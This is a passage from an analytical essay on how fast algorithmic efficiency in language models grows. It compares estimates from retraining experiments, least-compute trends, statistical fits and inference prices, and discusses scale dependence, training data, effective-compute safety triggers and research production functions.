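For language models, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained historical network designs with and without individual innovations. They started with the LSTM, a type of network that was common before the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the total efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues account for between 2012 and 2023 at 6,930x, or 2.2x a year.

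In an experiment, researchers set the compute themselves, so differences between developers cannot distort the result. But large training runs are expensive, so this study used runs of between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to about 10²³ FLOP to get the 6,930x figure. At a level of performance that a transformer reaches with only 10¹⁵ FLOP, the measured gain was 7.9x. The annual rate therefore depends on gains continuing to grow with scale, which nobody has tested at the larger scales. Epoch AI also notes that the experiments leave out improvements made after pretraining, and that the figure for better data comes from earlier literature.

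The experimenters also have to decide what counts as an old method. When Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, he kept its size but used a modern loss function, optimiser and regularisation, and its error rate fell by 60%. If experimenters use modern techniques like these to train the old network, later progress will look smaller.

### Tracking the least compute for a fixed score

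The second method uses existing models. The researcher picks a score, lists the models that reached it, and keeps only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. A line fitted to these models' training compute over time, on a logarithmic scale, slopes downward, and its steepness gives the growth rate of A.

Aaron Scher used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025, and he fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16x a year. A weighted average, using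 weights Scher chose, gives 57x.

The rates differ widely between individual lines. The compute needed to score 50 fell 2x a year, based on two models, while the compute needed to score 45 fell about 30,000x a year. The second line begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher acknowledges that nobody improved algorithms tenfold in that week. xAI had probably just used more compute than it needed to.

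Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued in the comments that such scattered results show that the method is unreliable. He first blamed Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both widely seen as inefficient. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell only to 44x, and Shah withdrew that claim. His other objections still stand. Newer models are more likely to be tuned for benchmarks, and more test questions have leaked into training data. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, also owe part of their performance to compute used at inference, which this method does not count.

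In practice, Scher and Shah did not disagree by much. Shah agreed that 3x a year is too low for progress of this kind. When asked, in effect, how much less compute would be needed to match a particular DeepSeek model one year after its release, Scher forecast 20x less and Shah about 13x less.

A comparison of two models from the same developer gives a rate in the same range. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks, which implies an efficiency gain of about 40x a year. This is only one pair, and Scher chose it because both models were near the frontier of efficiency.

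Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried the same method with a capability scale they built from 38 benchmarks. Their estimates ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. They considered these estimates too unreliable for their main result and put them in an appendix.

### Fitting a statistical model

A statistical fit, like Erdil and Besiroglu's for image recognition, can use models of every size and quality at once. For text, *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from the scaling law for loss and lets each term shrink with time:

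L = (a / N^α) × e^(−pt) + (b / D^β) × e^(−qt)

N and D again stand for parameters and training data, and t is the number of years since the reference date. The constants p and q measure how fast loss falls at a fixed size. Progress in the use of parameters has the same effect as making N grow at a rate of p/α a year, and progress in the use of data makes D grow at q/β. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the growth rate of A is the sum:

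g = p/α + q/β

The study fitted this to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on text from Wikipedia and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The training compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means algorithmic efficiency grew 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 study.

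The result holds up reasonably well when the formula changes. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best gave a median of 7.8 months, though with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation with updated data widened the 95% interval to between 1.5x and 64x a year.

The same kind of fit can estimate how much each cause contributed to past progress. For image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes about 45% of progress to compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes 60% to 95% to scaling and 5% to 40% to algorithms. These shares, like the rate itself, are uncertain because developers adopted new methods and larger training runs at the same time, which makes their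 effects hard to separate in the data.

### Whitfill's objection to the statistical fits

The formula assumes that everyone who trains a model in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could badly bias the result. Some developers have better methods than the average for their year, and they can see this in small experiments before they decide how large a training run to fund. The size of the run then depends partly on the quality of their methods, which is not in the data.

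Developers with the best methods may use less data, because they can beat their rivals without using more. The models with the most data would then come from developers with worse methods and perform less well than their size suggests. As a result, the fit would underestimate how much data helps, attribute too much of the improvement over the years to the passing of time, and overstate algorithmic progress. If the best developers instead have the largest datasets, the fit would understate algorithmic progress. Whitfill finds both cases plausible.

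To gauge the size of the error, he compares two estimates of β, the exponent on data. Experiments that hold the methods fixed give about 0.37, and the fit gives about 0.04. The rate of progress in the use of data is q/β, so an exponent nine times too small makes this rate nine times too high. The rate is logarithmic, so the correction divides the logarithm of annual growth by nine. If the whole estimate needed the same correction, 2.7x a year would fall to about 1.1x, and compute requirements would halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months.

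Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its dataset. Whitfill's simulations produce a smaller bias. He took the real dataset sizes and dates, assumed true progress of 45% a year, and varied the correlation between a developer's quality and its use of data. The fit gave 93% a year with a correlation of −0.5, and 16.5% with +0.5. These estimates are off by a factor of two to three, and the size of the error depends on how much developers are assumed to differ.

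The retraining experiments, which don't have this bias, gave an estimate of 2.2x a year. That is much closer to the original 2.7x than to 1.1x, which is evidence against the full ninefold correction. The evidence is weak because the 2.2x is itself an extrapolation.

Whitfill thinks the problem affects almost every estimate based on models that developers chose to train. Researchers could solve it by running more experiments, or by finding an event that changed how much compute developers could use without changing the quality of their methods.

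### Comparing a new model with an older scaling curve

A developer can measure its own progress more precisely than outsiders can. It trains several models of different sizes with one recipe and draws a curve of capability against training compute. When it later trains a model with a new recipe, it reads off how much compute the old recipe would have needed for the same score. If the old curve is S = k ln C + b, and the new model scores S′ with compute C′, then

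A = e^((S′ − b)/k) / C′

Suppose a model trained with the old recipe scores 40 with 10²⁴ FLOP and 50 with 10²⁵, and one trained with a new recipe scores 55 with 10²⁵. On the same trend, the old recipe would need about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach 55, so the new recipe is about 3.2x as efficient.

A developer knows the compute used for each of its models and can run the same tests on all of them. But the new model is usually better than anything on the old curve, so the developer has to extend the curve beyond its data. Developers also publish few such comparisons. The nearest thing to an inside estimate is a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic efficiency was growing about 4x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes him but doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure.

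Outsiders can try the same comparison with public models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI drew the old curve through earlier OpenAI models that don't reason step by step, and estimated an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year.

The main estimate by Ho and colleagues combines this method with a fit over time. It requires k, the amount by which capability rises for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute when the recipe stays the same. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, had enough data to estimate k, and the average was 0.168. The best available models improved by 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute explained. A therefore grows by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

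This estimate depends heavily on k. When k is smaller, extra compute raises capability less, so the old recipe needs more compute to match a better one. A gain of 0.3 units is worth 4.5x the compute at k = 0.20, the value for Llama 2, and 12x at k = 0.12, the value for Llama 3.1. Estimates calculated separately for each generation range, with their intervals, from 1x to 50x a year.

Ho and colleagues also estimated k from all models with known compute, whatever their recipe, which gave a rate of only 2.7x to 3.5x a year. This approach uses far more data, but larger models also tend to be newer and to have better methods, so the estimate of k includes some of the algorithmic progress. These lower rates are therefore probably underestimates.

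### The main estimates

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress from the prices providers charged to run models between April 2024 and November 2025. It uses these prices to calculate the cost of running each model through a benchmark. For models on the frontier of price and performance, the cost of achieving a given score fell 5x to 10x a year. To isolate the algorithmic part, the paper looks only at open-weight models, which anyone can run and whose prices competition keeps close to cost. Dividing out the fall in hardware prices then leaves an algorithmic efficiency gain of about 3x a year.

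This measures inference efficiency, so it does not estimate A, which is defined for training. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller network for longer, which does not reduce training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this 3x, Amodei's 4x and the older halving time of eight months nearly agree. Their agreement gives limited reassurance because one figure is for running models, another is for training them, and the third is a guess.

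The table gives each rate as a factor per year.

| Source | Models covered | Method | Rate | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Statistical fit, basic training only | 2.7x | 1.8–6.3x (95%) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2012–2023 | Retraining, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP | 2.2x | None reported |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | Up to 2025 | Llama scaling curves and a trend over time | 6x | 1–50x (across Llama generations) |
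| Ho and colleagues, appendix | Up to 2025 | Least compute for a fixed capability | 10x | 2–400x (range of results) |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Least compute for a fixed score | 16x or 57x | 2–200x (80%), around an overall view of 20x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Inference prices, adjusted for hardware and competition | 3.2x | 1.5–6.8x (90%) |
| Epoch AI newsletter | Recent models | Anson Ho's judgement, all training | 10x | 2–50x (80%) |
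| Tadepalli | Various | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5x | 1.5–7.5x |

Tadepalli's average, from October 2026, is the most recent figure and one of the lowest. He gives half the weight to the inference estimate because he is studying how much work automated researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips. He splits the other half equally among the 2.7x fit, Erdil and Besiroglu's result for image recognition, and the retraining study. He counts only the retraining study's gains that do not depend on scale, about 1.1x a year. That makes sense for his question, but a forecast of effective compute usually assumes that training runs will keep growing. Using the retraining study's full 2.2x would raise his average to about 2.8x.

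### Why the estimates differ

The highest figures measure how fast others catch up with a capability that already exists. Suppose the leading developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a year later a rival matches it with 10²⁴, so catch-up progress is 10x. In the same year, the leader trains another model with 10²⁵ FLOP and reaches a capability that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods, which is 3x progress at the frontier.

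Catch-up is often faster because the rival can use distillation, knows that the goal is achievable, and may have learned how the leader did it. Scher presents his 16x to 60x as a rate of catch-up, so it suits questions about how soon smaller developers could reproduce a dangerous capability. At his overall figure of 20x a year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later.

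The effective compute of the largest training runs depends on the rate of efficiency growth at the frontier. This rate is harder to observe because developers rarely scale up old methods. Estimates based on scaling curves come closest to measuring it, with 2x to 5x from the gpt-oss comparison and 6x from Ho and colleagues.

The estimates also cover different stages of training. The 2.7x estimate is for pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further (post-training) to improve it, such as by teaching it to follow instructions or to reason. Newer benchmark scores include the benefits of post-training, but the compute figures often leave out the compute it used. Scher believes that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for most of his models, in which case the omission makes little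 difference. If a model used equal compute for both stages, counting only pre-training would make it look twice as efficient as it was.

The estimates also use different tests. Loss on Wikipedia text changes smoothly and has meant the same thing for a decade. The index that Scher used gives considerable weight to agentic tasks, which developers in 2023 hardly trained for, so early models look weak on it and progress looks fast. Difficulty matters even within a single benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7.

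Finally, much of the disagreement may be noise. Twelve Llama models determine the main result of Ho and colleagues, and several of Scher's trend lines are fitted to only two or three models.

For frontier training, algorithmic efficiency growth of about 3x to 10x a year fits the evidence better than growth of 16x or more. The lower end mostly reflects pre-training. The upper end requires large gains from post-training and better data, which are plausible but poorly measured. Over three years, growth of 3x a year multiplies effective compute by 27, while 10x a year multiplies it by 1,000.

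### Compute-equivalent gains

Researchers can measure the benefit of a single improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to achieve the same effect without it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates a gain of 7.2x for the transformer at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 95% interval from 3.3x to 45.7x. A 7.2x gain equals nearly two years of progress at the study's average rate.

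The transformer lowered the removable part of the loss by 4.6%. That is equivalent to 7.2x the compute if the scaling exponent is about 0.024, but only 2.6x if it is 0.05. Whitfill's argument therefore applies to this estimate too. If the fit understates how much scale helps, it overstates how much compute the transformer saved.

Researchers also measure post-training improvements as compute gains. They test a model with and without a technique and estimate how much more training compute would have raised the score as much. If a technique adds 8 points on a test where ten times the compute adds 10 points, its gain is 10^0.8, or about 6.3x. Davidson and several co-authors applied this method in 2023 to techniques such as prompting a model to reason step by step, better fine-tuning and adding a search procedure. According to Epoch AI, their rough calculations usually gave gains of 5x to 30x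 for a single technique. For the early reasoning models, Epoch AI lists a gain of about 10x on science and mathematics tests.

These gains do not translate directly into a growth rate. Each one happens once, so the rate also depends on how often developers find new techniques. Two techniques that correct the same weakness will achieve less together than the product of their separate gains. A gain on a mathematics test may be much smaller on other tasks. Some techniques save training compute by using more inference compute, for example by having the model reason for longer before each answer.

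Epoch AI's list includes only one annual figure for post-training, 3x, which comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models. Multiplying it by 2.7x for pre-training gives about 8x a year, close to Ho's guess of 10x. This only weakly supports the guess, because Anthropic describes the 3x as an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

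### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic also tied testing to effective compute. It committed to checking its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from the same year, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Both companies have since revised their policies, so these multiples may no longer apply.

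A trigger based on effective compute accounts for better methods as well as larger training runs, while a limit on physical compute accounts only for larger runs. If a developer's physical compute grows 4x a year and its algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, its effective compute quadruples about every seven months and doubles about every three. If efficiency grows 10x a year instead, effective compute quadruples about every four and a half months and doubles in a little over two.

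The developer has to estimate A to know when a test is due, and outsiders usually cannot check the estimate. A developer that tracked only its pre-training loss would also miss gains from post-training. The three-month rule in Anthropic's first policy partly made up for this, because it did not depend on measuring efficiency.

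## Is an efficiency gain the same at every scale?

Some of the most important algorithmic improvements give a larger efficiency gain in larger training runs, so a developer with an enormous run benefits more from them than a developer with a small one. A growth rate such as 3x a year leaves out this difference because it treats algorithmic efficiency as depending only on the date.

### When A depends on C

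An improvement is scale-dependent if its efficiency gain changes with the amount of training compute. The old and new lines of capability against compute are then no longer parallel, and the formula becomes

E = A(C) × C

On a logarithmic scale, growth in effective compute now has three parts:

growth of E = growth of C + growth of A at fixed C + s × growth of C

Here s measures how strongly A responds to scale. If s is zero, the lines are parallel and the last term disappears. If s is 0.3, ten times the physical compute gives about 20 times the effective compute, even without new methods. The last term depends on both better methods and more hardware, so crediting it to either one alone is arbitrary.

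Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives an example of each kind. Layer normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, speeds up training in both small and large models. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, does little for small models but became important as models grew.

### Looking for a 22,000-fold gain

The main experimental evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies that training became about 22,000x more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the experimenters set out to explain this gain. They started with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern features with older ones, one at a time.

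Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function (the formula that each unit of the network applies to its input) saved 1.17x, a newer way of encoding word order saved 1.44x, and moving the normalisation step earlier saved 1.87x. Different schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, made less than 5% difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, came to less than 10x at this scale. Published estimates for changes they did not test added less than another 10x, which left most of the 22,000x unexplained.

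The gains also overlapped. The experimenters reversed four features at once to build a "retro" transformer. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 3.4x difference, but the measured difference was 1.33x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping parts one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part has improved.

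They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. To match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, an LSTM needed 6.3x as much compute (7.9x in a later revision of the paper). To match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 26x. The removable loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, which gives

s = 0.093 / 0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The design changes since 2017 barely altered the scaling exponent, which was 0.089 for the retro transformer.

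The second scale-dependent change corrected a mistake. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger networks. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. By the formula in the *Origin* paper, the efficiency gain from this correction is slight for small training runs, at about 1.2x for 10²⁰ FLOP, but rises to about 7x at 10²³ and 18x at 10²⁴.

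When the paper extends its estimates to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which it takes as the frontier of training compute in 2025, the total efficiency gain over an LSTM is 21,400x. The switch to the transformer accounts for a factor of 846 and Chinchilla scaling for a factor of nearly 10. Together they make up 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares this with a scenario in which compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155x instead of 21,400x, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of the 155x gain comes from the switch to transformers.

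The choice of reference also matters more than it does with parallel lines. Suppose developers keep training the same modern design, a transformer with a mixture of experts (a network that uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text), on increasing amounts of compute. In the paper's projection, efficiency grows 63% a year when the reference is an LSTM. When the reference is an ordinary transformer, the gain for the same models stays at 2x, so the growth rate is zero.

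### How far the evidence reaches

An estimate for 10²³ FLOP based on runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP extends the trend by five orders of magnitude, and the extension is even longer for the LSTM. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the largest LSTM run used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. An LSTM that needs 26x as much compute as a transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so even the 26x figure seems to come from a fitted curve rather than a completed run. A gain of 21,400x at the 2025 frontier implies an LSTM run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is more than ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest one in the experiments and about eight times Grok 4's estimated training compute.

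Small changes in the slope have large effects over such distances. The revised paper lowers its central estimate for 2023 from 6,930x to 3,360x. When it varies the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x. The two large changes still account for most of the gain across that range, so this finding is less sensitive to the exponents than the total is.

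Tuning is another source of doubt. The standard recipe for LSTMs used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to stop it from memorising a small dataset. With far more data available, turning dropout off improved the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about 8x the compute, as much as the transformer's whole advantage at the smallest scale. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so there might be better settings for large LSTMs that would shrink the gap.

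Other evidence suggests that the paper understates how much efficiency gains depend on scale. It counts mixture of experts as a constant 2x gain, but Forethought cites one study that found a 7x gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20x gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain kept growing with compute.

I find it convincing that the transformer scales better than the LSTM and that this explains part of the measured progress. However, the exact size of the gain at the frontier is almost unknown.

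### Davidson's two calculations

A developer that compares this year's methods with last year's avoids such long extrapolations, but it still has to choose a scale for the comparison. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows the choice with an example whose numbers he made up. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It can then measure the efficiency gain in two ways:

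| Scale of the comparison | Compute with 2026 methods | Compute that 2025 methods need to match it | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model's scale | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3.3x |
| The old model's scale | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5x |

Effective compute, measured in 2025-method FLOP, grew tenfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Extra hardware contributed 3x, and better methods at the old scale contributed 2.5x. The remaining 1.33x came from using the new methods at a larger scale.

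The right figure is 3.3x for a forecast in which training runs keep growing. Multiplying the new run's compute by 2.5 instead would give 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a quarter too low. If a chip shortage or a legal limit on training runs keeps compute fixed, the right figure is 2.5x. That figure also applies when asking whether AI systems could speed up their own improvement without more chips.

Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress in the first way, but every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so the two figures should be close. This is plausible but depends on the slope. His invented numbers imply an s of 0.26, at which a 1.5-fold increase in compute makes the two figures differ by only 11%. Davidson wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

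### How much of the gain comes from data?

A rival explanation is that developers improved their training data more than their algorithms. Epoch AI credits Beren Millidge with making the best case for this view. Developers used to train on nearly unfiltered web pages. They now use heavily processed text, much of it synthetic (written by other AI models), and tailor it to the tasks they want a model to perform. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. This spending suggests that developers find better data valuable, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

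*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested the idea directly by training models using combinations of seven public recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to the carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. The study scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

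The post describes the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But multiplying the two compute gains overstates the total, as it did in the retro-transformer test. The product is 44x, whereas the newest recipe and dataset together improved on the oldest pair by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years.

The 12x figure also depends on the benchmarks used. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, scored worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so knowledge of patents or code adds little to a model's score.

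Gains from filtering may shrink as models grow. A small model has limited capacity and benefits from careful selection, while a large one can also learn from mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which forces a developer to repeat it. Forethought cites one study's claim that, with enough compute, no filtering works best. Better architectures and better filtering may therefore move s in opposite directions.

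The experiment did not cover synthetic data or distillation. Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argued that a small model of fixed size improves again whenever developers distil it from a better large model. He was replying to a commenter who considered distillation a one-time gain, made when developers first adopted the technique. If he is right, the small model's efficiency depends on the scale of the large model's training run.

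### What the published rates include

Byrnes, who says he is not an expert on training language models, divides what people call algorithmic progress into five kinds. The last column of the table shows where each kind fits in E = A × C.

| Kind of improvement | Byrnes's estimate | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods, beyond the transformer itself | Probably under 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year | A |
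| Methods that let models handle longer texts | Important, but he gives no figure | Mostly new uses, hard to express as A |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Perhaps 3x to 20x on one set-up, with a ceiling | C, through utilisation |
| Better data, including distillation | Important, but he gives no general figure | A |
| Training on human feedback, long reasoning, tools | Not really a matter of efficiency | A, if the measure is a capability test |

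Commenters disputed the last row, because a researcher can express the gain from reasoning training as saved compute, at least on tasks that need reasoning.

Byrnes's categories help explain why both rival explanations can be right. The estimate that compute requirements halve about every eight months is based on loss measured on fixed collections of text. Cleaner or more specialised training data does little to reduce that loss, so scale dependence is the better explanation for that estimate. Estimates based on benchmarks, such as Scher's 16x a year, include much more of the gain from data.

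A commenter questioned whether the older estimate confuses scaling with progress. After 2018, its dataset contains models of different sizes from the same years, so if later models were no better than earlier ones with equal compute, the fit should show no progress. The argument holds in principle, but scaling and progress are hard to separate in the data.

Dario Amodei's guess of 4x a year would come to about 16,000x over seven years. Byrnes finds that implausible for methods alone and suspects double counting, though Amodei was describing the current rate and may think it was lower before. Suppose a company adds chips, and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster spends more time exchanging data. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. Inside the company this looks like a 1.5x gain from better software, but an outsider sees more chips at the usual utilisation.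 Counting both the chips and the 1.5x would overstate effective compute.

As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open-source language model by Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. He suggests that the 600-fold fall in cost could come from 6x cheaper hardware, 5x better learning methods, 2.5x from hardware-specific tuning and 8x from better data. Only the 5x and the 8x belong in A, and together they give about 1.7x a year. This is close to the 1.57x a year in the data experiment, but Byrnes picked his factors to fit the total, so the agreement is only weak evidence.

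### The puzzle of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out almost six years after GPT-2. At 10x a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in that time. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two designs do not look that different.

Scale dependence explains less of the puzzle than the *Origin* experiments might suggest. The largest gain in those experiments came from switching to the transformer, which GPT-2 already used, so that gain predates the period. The remaining gains come from Chinchilla scaling and mixture of experts, which DeepSeek-V3 uses. At 10²⁴ FLOP, taken here as a rough scale for that model, Chinchilla scaling gives a gain of about 18x, if a developer scaling up GPT-2 would otherwise have followed Kaplan's advice. Mixture of experts gives a further 2x to 20x, depending on the study.

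Better data and smaller changes in the recipe contribute the 15x from the joint comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Multiplying all the gains together gives 540x to 5,400x, or roughly 3x to 4x a year. A total gain of a million times would require another 200x to 2,000x from other sources.

Part of that could come from sources that nobody has measured well, such as synthetic data and reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3 also has features that the *Origin* experiments did not test, such as learning to predict several tokens at once. However, the calculation multiplies separate gains, which the experiments show overstates their combined effect, and it combines measurements from different scales.

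Even together, the two explanations do not account for a million. More likely, efficiency did not grow 10x a year for the whole period. Anson Ho, who gave 10x as his best guess, says he does not know what the rate was before the recent rise of post-training, and that progress may have sped up. He also points out that in the year before his February 2026 post, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this improvement more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

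### What a forecaster can multiply

If training compute keeps growing at about its past rate, a forecaster can still multiply C by A to get effective compute. Past growth in A at the frontier already includes the benefit of running new methods at larger scale, so the forecaster doesn't need to correct for it.

I would trust this for about one order of magnitude of physical compute beyond the runs used for the estimate, or roughly a year and a half at current growth. If the true s is between zero and the transformer's 0.39, ignoring it over a tenfold change in compute causes an error of at most 2.4x, which is small compared with the uncertainty in A. Over a thousandfold change, the error could reach 15x, and the slope may also have changed by then.

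A forecast that departs from the trend in compute also needs a different growth rate for A. Suppose that compute normally grows 4x a year, A grows 3x, and s is 0.26, as in Davidson's example. Scale then accounts for a factor of about 1.4 in the growth of A, and A would still grow 2.1x a year if compute stayed constant. If a chip shortage cuts the growth of compute to 2x, A grows about 2.5x. Effective compute then grows 5x a year, rather than the 6x that a fixed growth rate for A would give.

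A rate measured at small scale is safer than a frontier rate for estimating efficiency gains in small training runs. The data experiment's 1.57x a year is one such rate, for pre-training on public data. A developer who can distil a larger model may do far better.

The reference should be recent. A gain measured against an LSTM can keep growing for years while current methods stay the same, so it is a poor guide to how much new ideas will improve the next training run.

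## Does algorithmic progress depend on the supply of compute?

Algorithmic efficiency (A) and physical compute (C) probably aren't independent factors in the formula E = A × C. Researchers find better methods largely by training models and comparing the results, and these experiments need chips. A chip shortage could therefore slow the growth of A as well as lower C, which would make the formula harder to use than if the shortage affected only C.

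Experiments use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% was experiment compute, meaning compute used for training that did not directly shape a released model.

Work on algorithms now also uses inference compute, because developers run their own models to write code and help with research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

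### The research production function

A production function is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. For research on algorithms, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a function equivalent to

growth rate of A = θ × F(X, L)^λ / A^d

X is experiment compute and L is research labour. F combines them into a single measure of research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower if researchers working at the same time get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent d measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises and the easy improvements run out.

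Labour comes from people and from AI systems:

L = H + A × K / c

H is the number of human researchers, K is the inference compute the developer gives to AI researchers, and c is the compute needed to do one researcher's work with the reference year's methods. A appears here because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which can then improve the algorithms further.

The second formula describes a future in which an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. In 2026, AI mostly assists people, so its contribution is harder to express as a number of extra workers. The formula also assumes that gains in training efficiency carry over to inference, which is only roughly true.

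### Substitutes and complements

How much a chip shortage slows research depends on F. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, as with butter and margarine. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, as with a car and its fuel.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and experiment compute can replace each other in research. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows but experiment compute stays fixed, assuming both inputs start with equal weight.

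| σ | Relationship | Effort with 10x labour | Effort with 1,000x labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect complements | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | Complements | 1.8x | 2x |
| 1 | In between | 3.2x | 32x |
| 2.58 | Substitutes | 4.6x | 330x |

If labour and compute are complements, adding labour alone can raise research effort only up to a limit. In this example, with σ at 0.5, that limit is double the original effort.

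There are reasonable arguments on both sides. Better researchers can replace some compute with skill, by choosing experiments more carefully and trying ideas on small models first. But somebody eventually has to test an idea at a realistic scale. This matters most for scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit may hardly show in a small experiment.

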